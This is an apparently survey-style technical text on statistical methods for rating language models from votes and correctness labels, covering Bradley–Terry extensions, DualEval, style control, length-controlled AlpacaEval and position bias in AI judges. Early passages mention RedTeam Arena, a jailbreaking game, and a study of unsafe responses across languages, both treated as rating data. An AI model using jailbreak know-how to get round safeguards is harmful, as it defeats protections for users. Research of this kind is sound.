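A prompt's difficulty cancels because both sides face the same prompt. If only one side of a contest includes the prompt, its difficulty does not cancel. Hamilton and colleagues point out that the Bradley–Terry model can itself be read as this kind of contest, where beating competitor j means passing a test whose difficulty equals j's strength.

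Arena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, describes a game built on this principle in *An Open-Source, Community-driven Jailbreaking Platform*. The platform, RedTeam Arena, invites people to try to make language models misbehave. In its first game, Bad Words, a player tries to persuade a model to say a particular word. Each round pits the player against a combination of model and target word.

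The simplest rating system would treat each combination as a separate opponent. With 20 models and 1,000 target words, that would require 20,000 ratings and far more rounds than players are likely to supply. The platform instead adds up one rating for the model and one for the word, which reduces the number to 1,020. In the notation used here,

P(player wins) = σ(s − m − d),

where s is the player's skill, m is the model's resistance and d is the difficulty of the word. A player with skill 1 facing a model with resistance 0.5 wins 62% of rounds at d = 0 and 18% at d = 2. Repeated rounds with different words therefore reveal d.

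Arena calls the general form the extended Bradley–Terry model. Each side can have several components. A list x contains −1 for each component on the first side, 1 for each one on the second side and 0 for the rest. The win probability is σ(x·θ), where θ holds all the ratings, which ordinary logistic regression can estimate. RedTeam Arena updates its ratings after each round, while Agent Arena, a related project, fits all its results together to rate models, tools and frameworks.

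In the same scheme, an ordinary preference vote has generator i and the prompt on one side, and generator j and the same prompt on the other. The prompt contributes 1 and −1, which sum to 0, so the regression cannot estimate the prompt's rating from such votes.

The ratings in RedTeam Arena still need a convention to fix their values, because adding 1 to every player's skill and every word's difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does moving a constant from the words to the models. RedTeam Arena adds a penalty on large ratings, which selects one solution. The rating model also assumes that language models and words don't interact, so the sum m + d cannot represent a language model's special protection against one particular word.

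### Difficulty from pass-or-fail results

Tests that judge each response alone also reveal prompt difficulty, and they can separate more than one kind of difficulty. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 model configurations with harmful requests in ten languages. Each configuration answered each of 3,150 prompts ten times. A GPT-5.2 judge graded the 1.9 million responses, and the researchers then counted each one as safe or unsafe.

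One study fitted a two-parameter item response model in which difficulty has three parts: the difficulty of the request in English, the general difficulty of the language, and an extra amount for that request in that language. The generator's quality, here its resistance to harmful requests, can also differ by language. To keep these parts separate, the study set the language terms to zero for English and assumed that the extra amount was close to zero for 40 anchor requests, chosen because their difficulty seemed to vary little between languages. The model separated safe from unsafe responses with an AUROC of 0.940, or 0.875 for a language left out of the fitting.

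If a rater compared two generators' responses to the same request in the same language, all three parts of the difficulty would cancel, leaving the discrimination and the generators' language-specific strengths. Those strengths matter in these data because 22 of the 61 configurations were most often unsafe in English, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Grok configurations without reasoning gave unsafe responses to 35.4% of English requests and 18.8% of Bengali ones, while GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

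The ten repeated answers also made the estimates more reliable. In a simulation where a single trait determined safety, the main statistical component explained 24% of the variation with one answer per prompt and 73% with ten.

### DualEval's equations

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) combine pass-or-fail results with preferences in *DualEval*. They had 18 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Llama 4 Maverick, each write one response to every prompt. They fitted the data separately for four domains. The coding domain and a mixed domain of specialist knowledge each have 300 benchmark questions with known answers and 300 open-ended prompts from Chatbot Arena. Maths has 200 of each. The fourth domain, everyday requests, has 500 Arena prompts and no benchmark questions.

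The first equation is the two-parameter model from educational testing, with the discrimination a_q of prompt q restricted to positive values:

p_iq = σ(a_q(θ_i − b_q)).

On a benchmark question, the fitting procedure compares p_iq directly with the label, correct or incorrect. On an Arena prompt nobody observes success as such, so a second equation turns two success chances into a preference:

P(i beats j on prompt q) = σ(γ(p_iq − p_jq)).

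The number γ is the same for all prompts in a domain. The procedure estimates it from the data, with a penalty that pulls it towards 4.

Difficulty no longer cancels, because the equation subtracts it inside a curve and only then takes the difference. With a = 1, γ = 4 and qualities of 1 and 0, the results are:

| Difficulty b | Success chance at quality 1 | Success chance at quality 0 | Stronger generator's win rate |
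|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 99.3% | 98.2% | 51% |
| 0 | 73.1% | 50.0% | 72% |
| 4 | 4.7% | 1.8% | 53% |

The win rate depends only on p_i − p_j, as it did when raters chose at random between two passes or two failures. For generators of similar quality, the equation behaves like a Bradley–Terry model with discrimination γa·p(1 − p). With a = 1 and γ = 4, the discrimination is 1 when the generators succeed half the time and 0.08 when they succeed 2% of the time. DualEval therefore treats difficulty as a cause of low discrimination. The equation also caps the win rate at σ(γ), which is 98% when γ is 4, however large the gap in quality.

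The preferences between one pair of generators can still fit two different prompt difficulties. In the example, the win rate is 53% both at b = 4, where the prompt is much too hard for the two generators, and at b = −3, where it is much too easy. Results from stronger generators can show which difficulty is right. With qualities of 3 and 2, the better one would win 65% of the time on the hard prompt and 50% on the easy one.

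### Anchors and pairs of bad responses

Each correctness label records whether a response succeeded, regardless of how other responses did, so together the labels place the generators' qualities relative to the difficulty of the benchmark questions. The difficulties of the Arena prompts are then set relative to the same generators. Adding a constant to every quality and every difficulty would still leave the model's predictions unchanged, so Li and colleagues fix that constant by setting the average quality to zero.

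Two coding questions show what DualEval's estimates mean. Only the five strongest of the 18 generators solved "Stone XOR", so it has a moderate difficulty of 0.36 and a very high discrimination of 72.7. No generator solved "Min of Restricted Sum", which has a difficulty of 1.57. When every generator fails, the labels set only a lower limit on difficulty, and the exact value depends on the penalty that DualEval applies to large parameters.

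The preferences in DualEval come from a reward model that scored every response, not from human votes. Li and colleagues standardised each score by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, then used σ(z_i − z_j) as the target probability that i beats j, where z is the standardised score. This made the design practical. With eighteen responses, each prompt has 153 pairs, so human votes on every pair for the 300 coding prompts would have required 45,900 comparisons.

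Li and colleagues discarded pairs with nearly equal scores as ties. They handled a pair differently if even its better response had a low score (roughly the bottom 15% of pairs). For these "both-bad" pairs, they ignored which response was slightly better and added a penalty, −log(1 − p_i) − log(1 − p_j), with a weight of 0.2, where p_i and p_j are the model's estimates of each generator's chance of success. Before weighting, the penalty is 1.39 if both chances are 50% and 0.21 if both are 10%. The penalty lowers both estimates, which raises the estimated difficulty of the prompt.

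Both-bad pairs supply the absolute information that preferences lack, but DualEval may misidentify some of them. It counts a pair as bad if the reward model's scores for both responses are low compared with scores on other prompts. The reward model learned from more than five million human preferences. If those compared responses to the same prompt, as Arena votes do, any amount the prompt added to both scores cancelled out, so the preferences did not determine the model's average score on each prompt. DualEval may therefore have flagged some prompts only because the reward model gives low scores to all responses to them, whatever their quality. Li and colleagues checked how often the reward model picks the human winner within a pair, which cannot detect this problem. Chatbot Arena lets visitors mark both responses as bad, and those votes would be more direct evidence.

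### Rankings and accuracy

Li and colleagues compared DualEval with a model fitted only to correctness labels and a Bradley–Terry model fitted only to the reward model's preferences. They withheld a fifth of the questions and averaged the results over three random splits. The table gives rank agreement as Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical.

| Domain | Fitted to | Accuracy on withheld pairs | Rank agreement with correctness labels | Rank agreement with preferences |
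|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Correctness only | 0.731 | 1.000 | 0.773 |
| Coding | Preferences only (Bradley–Terry) | 0.809 | 0.773 | 1.000 |
| Coding | Both (DualEval) | 0.778 | 0.959 | 0.878 |
| Maths | Correctness only | 0.641 | 1.000 | 0.571 |
| Maths | Preferences only (Bradley–Terry) | 0.730 | 0.571 | 1.000 |
| Maths | Both (DualEval) | 0.682 | 0.990 | 0.734 |
| Specialist knowledge | Correctness only | 0.701 | 1.000 | 0.695 |
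| Specialist knowledge | Preferences only (Bradley–Terry) | 0.806 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Specialist knowledge | Both (DualEval) | 0.780 | 0.893 | 0.940 |

DualEval predicts the winner correctly less often than plain Bradley–Terry in all three domains. Because a is always positive, a generator with higher θ has a higher chance of success on every prompt, and DualEval always predicts that it will win. Difficulty and discrimination change only the confidence of the prediction. Accuracy therefore depends entirely on how each method ranks the 18 generators. Bradley–Terry has an advantage because it fits its ranking to preferences alone, while DualEval fits its ranking to both preferences and correctness, so DualEval's lower accuracy does not mean that the prompt terms are wrong.

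Bradley–Terry's rankings agreed more closely than DualEval's with an outside check, the public Arena leaderboards, which are based on human votes. Agreement was 0.851 for Bradley–Terry and 0.845 for DualEval in coding, 0.860 and 0.703 in maths, and 0.874 and 0.833 in specialist knowledge. DualEval's ranking is therefore no better for predicting human preferences here. Its advantage is that the same scale also accounts for which generators answer correctly.

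A single ranking of 18 generators by average score predicts 81% of the coding pairs. In the other 19%, the generator with the lower average wrote the higher-scoring response. These upsets could reflect consistent strengths on particular prompts, luck in sampling or errors by the reward model. Since each generator answered each prompt only once, the data cannot separate consistent strengths from luck.

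### Calibration against a reward model

To test calibration, Li and colleagues withheld a random fifth of the individual results instead of whole questions, so the model could estimate each prompt's parameters from the remaining results. They report an expected calibration error (the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies after grouping predictions by size) of 0.04 to 0.07 for correctness and 0.01 to 0.03 for preferences.

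The second figure measures agreement with the targets σ(z_i − z_j), not with votes. When Li and colleagues counted each target as a win or a loss, the error rose to between 0.07 and 0.16. They attribute the rise to rounding, which turns a target of 0.55 into a full win.

There are two further reasons not to read the targets as human vote probabilities. One is the standardisation. If the scores had a standard deviation of 3, a gap of 3 would mean a 95% chance of winning according to the reward model itself but would become a target of 73%. The other is that the reward model often disagrees with people. It picked the human winner in 73.9% of coding pairs, 87.5% of maths pairs, 71.5% of specialist pairs and 74.2% of everyday pairs. If its mistakes on coding were independent of DualEval's, DualEval would pick the human winner only about 63% of the time. (The two sets of mistakes probably overlap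 to some extent, so this is only a rough guide.)

Li and colleagues do not report the calibration error of plain Bradley–Terry on the same pairs. DualEval's low error shows that it fits its targets well, but without that baseline we cannot tell whether difficulty and discrimination are responsible. A fair test would compare both methods on human votes, using a measure that accounts for confidence.

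### What the absolute evidence contributes

In an experiment on the coding domain, Li and colleagues removed the both-bad penalty and left the rest of the method unchanged. The estimated success chances became worse at separating both-bad pairs from others, with AUROC falling from 0.903 to 0.622, while accuracy in predicting winners barely changed, from 0.778 to 0.771. Keeping the ties in the data made little difference to either measure.

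This is roughly what we would expect from the cancellation. Preferences determine which response is better almost as well without the penalty, but they contain little information about whether either response is good. The result of 0.622 is still above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the pattern of preferences across 18 generators, together with the correctness labels on other questions, contains some information about difficulty. The experiment cannot show that the flagged responses were actually bad, because the same reward-model threshold defined both the training penalty and the test.

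Li and colleagues also replaced their reward model with a public one, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which agrees with people less often. DualEval's rankings under the two reward models correlated at 0.963 in coding, 0.992 in maths and 0.835 in specialist knowledge. In the everyday domain, which has no correctness labels, the correlation was only 0.25.

Li and colleagues conclude that the labels stabilise the scale. The labels do make the ranking more stable, but partly because they outweigh the preferences. A ranking based only on correctness would be identical under any reward model. The added stability did not make the ranking a better guide to preferences. With the public reward model, DualEval predicted the original reward model's coding preferences with an accuracy of 0.591, compared with 0.680 for a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same public scores. The missing labels may not be the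 only reason for the everyday domain's low correlation, because its prompts also differ from those in the other domains.

### Predicting a leaderboard from the prompt

DualEval cannot represent a generator that is best at code and worst at poetry, because it gives each generator a single quality per domain. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, allow the whole ranking to change from prompt to prompt. They train a language model that takes a prompt as input and produces one Bradley–Terry score for every generator. The chance that i beats j on prompt x is then

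σ(θ_i(x) − θ_j(x)).

The network is trained with the same loss as a reward model, but its only input is the prompt, so it can predict the vote before either generator has answered.

In terms of the combined model, θ_i(x) covers the generator's average quality, its lasting strengths on that kind of prompt and the prompt's discrimination. The network can give all generators similar scores on a prompt where quality differences hardly show. Difficulty still cancels, because adding the same amount to every generator's score on a prompt doesn't change any prediction. Low scores for all generators therefore don't indicate that the prompt is hard.

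A model that distinguishes between types of prompt can predict votes better than one that gives each generator a single score. Suppose that generator A wins 80% of votes against B on coding prompts and 40% on poems, and that each type makes up half of the votes. The single-score model gives A a 60% chance on every prompt, so it always picks A and is right 60% of the time. The model that distinguishes the two types picks A for code and B for poems, and is right 70% of the time. Its average log loss, which training minimises, is 0.587, compared with 0.673 for the single-score model. If A instead won 80% of votes on one kind of coding prompt and 60% on another, distinguishing between them would improve the predicted probabilities but not the accuracy, because A is the favourite on both.

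Frick and colleagues report that prompt-specific leaderboards captured differences between models in Chatbot Arena data better than the averaged leaderboard did. Their router, which sends each prompt to the model with the best predicted result, reached first place on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard in January 2025. This is good evidence that generators differ in lasting ways that can be predicted from a prompt's text, because without interactions between model and prompt, the router would send every prompt to the same model.

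### New prompts and the data each method needs

Prompt-to-Leaderboard can produce scores for a prompt that nobody has used before. DualEval cannot estimate a new prompt's difficulty or discrimination until several generators have answered it and someone has graded or compared the answers. Until then, it can only apply its general ranking. A new generator, however, is easier to add to DualEval, which needs to estimate one number for it and can do so from its results on prompts with known parameters. Prompt-to-Leaderboard needs an additional output and enough votes on varied prompts to learn which prompts the new generator answers well.

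The two methods also suit different data. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a catalogue entry for a public set of 128,287 votes on 53 models, notes that different pairs of models almost never share an arena prompt. Most prompts therefore have a single vote, which is too few to estimate a and b separately. The Prompt-to-Leaderboard method handles this by learning from similar prompts, although each of the 1,378 possible pairs has only 93 votes on average. DualEval needs a full grid in which many generators answer every prompt, and its comparisons came from a reward model.

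DualEval's parameters are easier to interpret than Prompt-to-Leaderboard's scores. A high b and a low a have a definite meaning, at least on benchmark questions. An analyst can inspect a prompt whose results look wrong, and can also use the parameters to choose informative prompts. Prompt-to-Leaderboard's scores show which generators should do well on a prompt, but not whether the reason is difficulty, subject matter or the style that voters prefer on such prompts. The scores also depend on how well a network generalises from text, so they could be wrong for unusual prompts in ways that are hard to notice.

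An ordinary reward model also takes the prompt as input, so it can represent both remaining effects without extra terms. It can spread its scores more widely on discriminating prompts than on others, and it can respond directly to the quality of each answer. Bakshi and colleagues therefore caution that their findings about generator scores do not show that reward models use the wrong scale. Explicit prompt terms are most useful when each prompt has many comparisons or when the analyst has correctness labels. With one vote per prompt, the reward model has to learn from the text how discriminating each prompt is, and a score gap of 1 may reflect a small difference in quality on a discriminating prompt or a large one on a less discriminating prompt.

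## Adjusting for length, formatting and presentation order

Length, formatting and screen position can differ between the two responses, so their effects on a vote do not cancel the way the effect of prompt difficulty does. The combined model adjusts for these effects by including the measured differences as covariates in its w·z term.

### How a covariate enters the regression

In 2024 LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced "style control", which adjusts for length in tokens and for the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* sets out the calculation. The first step turns each feature into a relative difference between response A, on the left, and response B:

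(feature_A − feature_B) / (feature_A + feature_B).

Answers of 500 and 520 tokens get a value of −0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens get −0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. The second step normalises these values so that the coefficients of different features are comparable. The third fits the generator scores and the feature weights together by logistic regression:

P(A wins) = σ(θ_A − θ_B + w·z),

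where z holds the normalised differences. Suppose that a verbose generator wins 60% of its votes against a rival, which is a gap of 0.41 in log-odds. If its answers are one unit longer on the normalised scale and the length weight is 0.25, the regression attributes 0.25 of the gap to length and 0.16 to the generator. At equal lengths, the generator would then win about 54% of the time.

LMSYS estimated weights of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the weights are per standard deviation, a response one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival gets 56% of the votes. Each weight depends on which other features are in the regression. Without length, the weight for lists rises to 0.111, presumably because responses with more lists are usually longer.

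The table shows how the adjustment changed some generators' ranks. Generators can share a rank when their scores are too close to separate.

| Generator | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Claude 3 Opus gained more from the formatting adjustment than from the length adjustment, although length has the largest weight. The change in a generator's score depends on the weight multiplied by how much the generator's style usually differs from its opponents'.

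### Tone and emojis

In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues) also adjusted for the number of emojis and the tone of the response. A Gemini model sorted the responses into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Length still had by far the largest weight, 0.238. The weights for tone ran from −0.043 for negative to 0.029 for very positive, and the weight for emojis was close to zero (−0.004). After this adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose.

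Before any adjustment, very positive responses won 64% of votes against neutral ones, and very negative responses won 54%. Chen and colleagues suggest that some of the votes for the negative responses came from users who had asked the model to insult them. A single tone weight for all prompts applies equally to these requested insults and to needless hostility.

### What Arena's leaderboard does now

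Style control appears to be the default for Arena's text leaderboard, though the evidence is indirect. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena made ordinary Bradley–Terry the default for its Search leaderboard in August 2025 because style has different effects there, which implies that the style-controlled version was the default elsewhere. Arena's *FAQ* also describes style control as part of its rating method. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control, and its code, image and video leaderboards in only one version.

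The default probably adjusts for length and formatting but not tone. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* accompanied a release of 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025. For style control, the data include counts of tokens and Markdown elements (headers, lists and bold text), but they have no tone labels. The style weights were fairly stable over time.

In May 2026 Arena added two more covariates to the text, vision, search and document leaderboards. It had begun turning some ordinary chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models, and noticed two biases in the resulting votes. Users favoured the response on the left, and models did better when the earlier turns of the chat came from a model by the same organisation. Similarly, in the 2025 data, Gemini models won more often in later turns if the preceding response also came from a Gemini model.

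### Showdown

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a second leaderboard with style controls. Users of Scale's chat application occasionally see two responses, one from the model they were already using and one from another. The regression includes an intercept, an indicator for the model already in use, and the differences between the two responses in token count, Markdown elements and loading time. Responses 2,000 tokens longer than the alternative won 67% of the time, while those 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%.

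| Generator | No style control | Loading time only | Length only | Formatting only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The adjustment for formatting helps o3, whose raw output often lacked Markdown. The loading-time weight is more surprising, because users preferred slower responses. Scale AI suggests that users may think a slower response is more carefully thought out, but says an unmeasured factor could also explain the pattern. That factor could be answer quality, since Claude models with extended thinking are slower and beat the same models without it on difficult prompts.

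### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Researchers corrected for length in automatic evaluation before either leaderboard introduced its style controls. AlpacaEval compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, and also used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Developers could raise their models' scores by making their answers longer. The baseline's own win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, depending on how much detail it was asked to give.

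Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, modelled the judge's preference for generator i over baseline j on instruction x with three terms:

P(i beats j) = σ(θ_i − θ_j + φ_i·tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_i − ψ_j)·d_x).

The first term compares the generators. In the second term, Δ is the difference in length, s its standard deviation and φ_i the length weight for generator i. The tanh function levels off, so increasing an already large difference in length has little further effect. The third term lets the generators respond differently to instruction x.

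d_x measures how hard an instruction is for the baseline relative to the other generators. Dubois and colleagues first estimated d_x in one regression over every generator on the leaderboard, with ψ_i − ψ_j fixed at 1. They then held d_x constant and fitted the remaining parameters separately for each generator, so that adding a new generator would not change existing scores. Finally, they set the length term to zero and averaged the predicted win probabilities over all instructions.

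After the correction, the baseline model's win rate stayed between 41.9% and 51.6% when it was asked for more or less detail. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although a bootstrap test of the increase gave a p-value of 0.07. Arena's scores at the time still reflected its raters' preference for longer responses, so the higher correlation suggests that GPT-4 Turbo favoured length more than people did, but does not show that people should ignore length.

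The benchmark is now mainly of historical interest because its baseline and judge are several generations old. LMSYS cited the method when it introduced style control, which applies the same idea to human votes but uses one length weight for all generators. Automatic evaluation has also moved towards judges trained on human votes. Arena's *Product Changelog* records the July 2026 launch of AutoEvals, which rank models using reward models based on millions of users' preferences.

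### Presentation order

AlpacaEval randomised the order of the two responses, which prevents a generator from gaining an advantage by always appearing first. Evaluators often show an AI judge both orders and average the results. Neither precaution removes all the effects of position bias.

*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a habit of favoring one position can make a judge look unreliable. For example, a judge with reliability β = 1 might choose the first of two equally good responses 90% of the time. If one response is better by 1 unit, this judge picks it 96% of the time when it comes first and 23% when it comes second. The average is 60%, compared with 73% without the habit, so the judge's reliability appears to be 0.39 instead of 1.

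The cause is again that the logistic curve flattens away from even odds. At a win probability P, its slope is P(1 − P), which is 0.25 at even odds and 0.09 at 90%. A small quality gap therefore changes this judge's votes only 0.09/0.25 = 36% as much as it would without the habit. Liu and colleagues write this factor as 1 − D², where D is the share of votes for the first position minus the share for the second when the responses are equally good. In the example, D is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the factor is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36.

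Their model, OSCAR, keeps the position of each response in the data and estimates the habit directly:

P(A wins) = σ(β_k(θ_A − θ_B) + p_k + l_k L + f_k F),

where p_k is judge k's preference for the first position. L is the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths, divided by its standard deviation. F is 1 if only response A comes from the judge's own model family, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. Unlike the combined model, OSCAR gives each rater its own covariate weights.

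Liu and colleagues tested it on 65,208 judgments from four datasets, each with 10 to 20 AI judges. One judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, chose the first response in more than 99% of cases where it saw the same pair in both orders. Including position habits in the model raised the estimated reliability of 14 of the 15 judges that could be compared, measured on prompts not used to estimate those habits. Llama 4 Scout's reliability rose from 0.36 to 0.67. The predicted factor 1 − D² closely matched the observed changes, with a correlation of 0.99 between their logarithms. Averaging the two orders almost fully restored most judges' reliability, but left Llama 4 Scout's at 54% of its position-adjusted value.

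The next table gives the log loss on withheld prompts, where lower is better and a coin flip scores 0.693.

| Dataset | Reliability only | With length | With position | OSCAR (all terms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-House | 0.623 | 0.622 | 0.482 | 0.481 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.609 | 0.605 | 0.505 | 0.500 |
| MT-Bench | 0.521 | 0.519 | 0.437 | 0.436 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.615 | 0.609 | 0.529 | 0.522 |

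Position accounts for nearly all of the improvement, but much of that improvement comes from predicting which slot a judge will favour rather than from measuring quality. Predicting human votes with scores learned from the AI judges is a stricter test. On MT-Bench, adding position reduced the log loss on human votes from 0.569 to 0.560. It also moved GPT-4 above claude-v1, so that the ranking of all six generators matched the ranking from 1,689 human votes. Adding position therefore does improve estimates of generator quality, but by much less than the improvement shown in the table. In simulations, OSCAR found the best generator in 96 of 100 runs, but the simulated judges had exactly the kinds of bias that it models.

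### Does the adjustment remove real quality?

An experimenter can assign the order of two responses at random, so a position weight has a clear causal meaning. A length weight is harder to interpret because length is not randomized, and a longer answer may contain padding or a step that a shorter answer omits. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the reasoning could make an answer both longer and better.

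Suppose that the log-odds of a vote equal the difference in quality plus w for each unit of extra length, and that in comparisons between the same two generators, an answer one unit longer is better by κ on average. A regression with no direct measure of quality then gives length a weight of about w + κ. An estimate of 0.25 could reflect only the effect of length itself on raters, or it could combine a length effect of 0.10 with 0.15 for useful detail. In the second case, adjusting for length takes 0.25 off the score of a generator whose answers are one unit longer than its rivals', although 0.15 of that was real quality. If longer answers were worse on average, κ would be negative and the adjustment would remove too little.

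Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator, a variable through which the choice of generator affects the vote. Setting the length difference to zero removes the whole effect that passes through length, including any advantage a generator gains by explaining more. If the regression is right, the result shows how the generators would compare at equal length. That comparison is useful for discouraging padding, but the generator that wins it is not necessarily the better one. Arena publishes adjusted and unadjusted leaderboards side by side, which at least lets readers see how much the adjustment changes the results.

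### When a generator is always verbose

Predicting votes at equal length also requires data from responses of similar length, a condition statisticians call positivity. If generator A always writes 800 tokens and B always writes 400, the votes between them identify only the sum of the quality gap and the length effect. A length weight can be estimated from comparisons between other generators, but using it to predict votes for A and B requires assuming that the same weight applies to them and that A's answers would be just as good at half the length.

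Dubois and colleagues show how badly such extrapolation can fail. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The only answers near the baseline's length were good ones, so the regression predicted that the shortened answers would also win often at that length. The true win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. Penalizing the length weight, so that the regression attributes poor results to the generator before length, reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the true rate.

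Averaging a generator's win rate when its answer is longer with its win rate when its answer is shorter does not solve the problem. When one group has few comparisons, a handful of results can dominate the average. The same attack raised this measure by 40.8 points.

Other covariates can be confounded with quality in the same way. Liu and colleagues prove that if all generators and judges belong to two model families, a change in the generators' scores can exactly offset a change in the judges' family preferences. Adding judges from a third family can separate the two effects. Similarly, collecting answers of different lengths from each generator can help separate length from quality. Asking for concise and detailed answers would provide this variation, but a generator asked to be brief may also leave out useful material, so the answers may differ in content as well as length.

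### Edited pairs

A more direct approach is to change one feature of a response and see whether raters' preferences change. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites avoids mistaking the general effects of rewriting for the effect of the feature. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

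Across the five features, people's choices correlated weakly and negatively with the exaggerated feature, averaging −0.12, compared with +0.36 for a strong reward model. This gives some support to the worry about adjustment. Longer responses tend to win in natural votes, but people on average do not reward such features when researchers add them deliberately, so part of the natural association may come from useful content that accompanies length.

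List formatting seems to be an exception. The models preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs. The reward models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15%, so people evidently liked the lists too. A preference for formatting can be genuine even when the content is roughly constant. Whether a leaderboard should remove it depends on whether its users think lists help the reader or are just decoration.

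Changing only one feature is difficult. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the short answer says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version adds jogging, cycling and a duration of 30 minutes a day, which some readers would count as useful detail. Comparing an edited pair also measures the effect of only one way of lengthening an answer, and another way might have a different effect.

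The opposite approach is to improve the content and leave the rest unchanged. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo make small improvements to answers from Llama 3 8B and treated the revised version as preferred. The two versions shared 43% of their distinct tokens on average, compared with 24% when GPT-4 Turbo wrote an answer from scratch. Such pairs contain fewer irrelevant differences, but the preferred version always comes from the stronger model, so that model's style can still predict the label.

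Edited pairs could also improve the regression. If length alone had a weight of 0.10 in those pairs, an analyst could fix the weight at 0.10 instead of estimating 0.25 from natural votes. The remaining 0.15 would stay in the generator's score, which is correct if it reflects useful detail. The analyst would still have to assume that the effect measured on edited answers holds for natural ones, and an experiment with a few hundred pairs would estimate it only roughly.

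## Estimating how reliable each rater is

Adjusting for position and length removes some reasons a rater can look unreliable, but raters also differ in how well they distinguish better responses from worse ones and in how carefully they vote. When the data include who cast each vote, a model can estimate these differences from the pattern of agreement between raters, without test questions with known answers.

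### Reversed votes and shallow slopes

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, proposed a model called Crowd-BT for votes from paid online workers. It assumes that rater k casts a share q_k of votes as Bradley–Terry predicts and reverses the rest. If the better response leads by a quality gap Δ, then

P(better response wins) = q_k σ(Δ) + (1 − q_k) σ(−Δ).

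A rater with q = 1 is fully reliable, one with q = 1/2 votes at random, and one with q = 0 reverses every vote. Reversals need not be deliberate. A rater who guesses on 40% of pairs and votes reliably on the rest has the same vote probabilities as one who reverses 20% of votes, because a guess reverses the reliable vote half the time.

Slope models describe a different weakness. They use the reliability β_k from the combined model:

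P(better response wins) = σ(β_k Δ).

In Thurstone's terms, a rater with β = 0.5 perceives each response with errors twice as large as a rater with β = 1. Tao Jin and colleagues proposed two such models in 2020, heterogeneous Bradley–Terry–Luce (HBTL), which uses the logistic curve, and heterogeneous Thurstone Case V (HTCV), which uses the normal curve, Φ(β_k Δ/√2).

The two approaches agree for small gaps when β = 2q − 1. The table compares a rater who reverses 20% of votes with a rater whose slope is 0.6.

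| Quality gap Δ | Fully reliable rater | Crowd-BT, q = 0.8 | Slope model, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 57% | 57% |
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 65% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 77% |
| 5 | 99% | 80% | 95% |

In Crowd-BT the error rate never falls below 20%, however obvious the right choice is. This fits a rater who clicks without reading, since that person does no better on easy pairs. In the slope model errors become rarer as the gap grows, which fits a rater who reads carefully but lacks expertise, and who might miss a subtle bug in a program but would notice an answer in the wrong language.

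The choice also determines how strongly one surprising vote can affect the estimated gap. Suppose this rater votes for the worse response when the current estimate of the gap is 5. In the slope model, that vote pulls the estimate down with a force of 0.57 (the size of the derivative of its log-probability with respect to the gap). In Crowd-BT the force is 0.02, because under that model nearly all such votes come from carelessness. At a gap of 1 the forces are similar, 0.39 and 0.33. The two approaches should therefore give similar results on closely matched pairs and differ mainly on data with many lopsided pairs, such as those between a very strong and a very weak generator.

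*Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) describes a step in fitting Crowd-BT that helps when votes are scarce. The step adds an imaginary item and a perfect rater who compares it with every real item twice, so that it wins once and loses once. This keeps the scores finite and connects items that nobody has compared. The paper also extends Crowd-BT to a model called FactorBT, in which votes that don't follow quality depend on irrelevant features such as screen position instead of being reversed.

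### Fitting reliability and quality together

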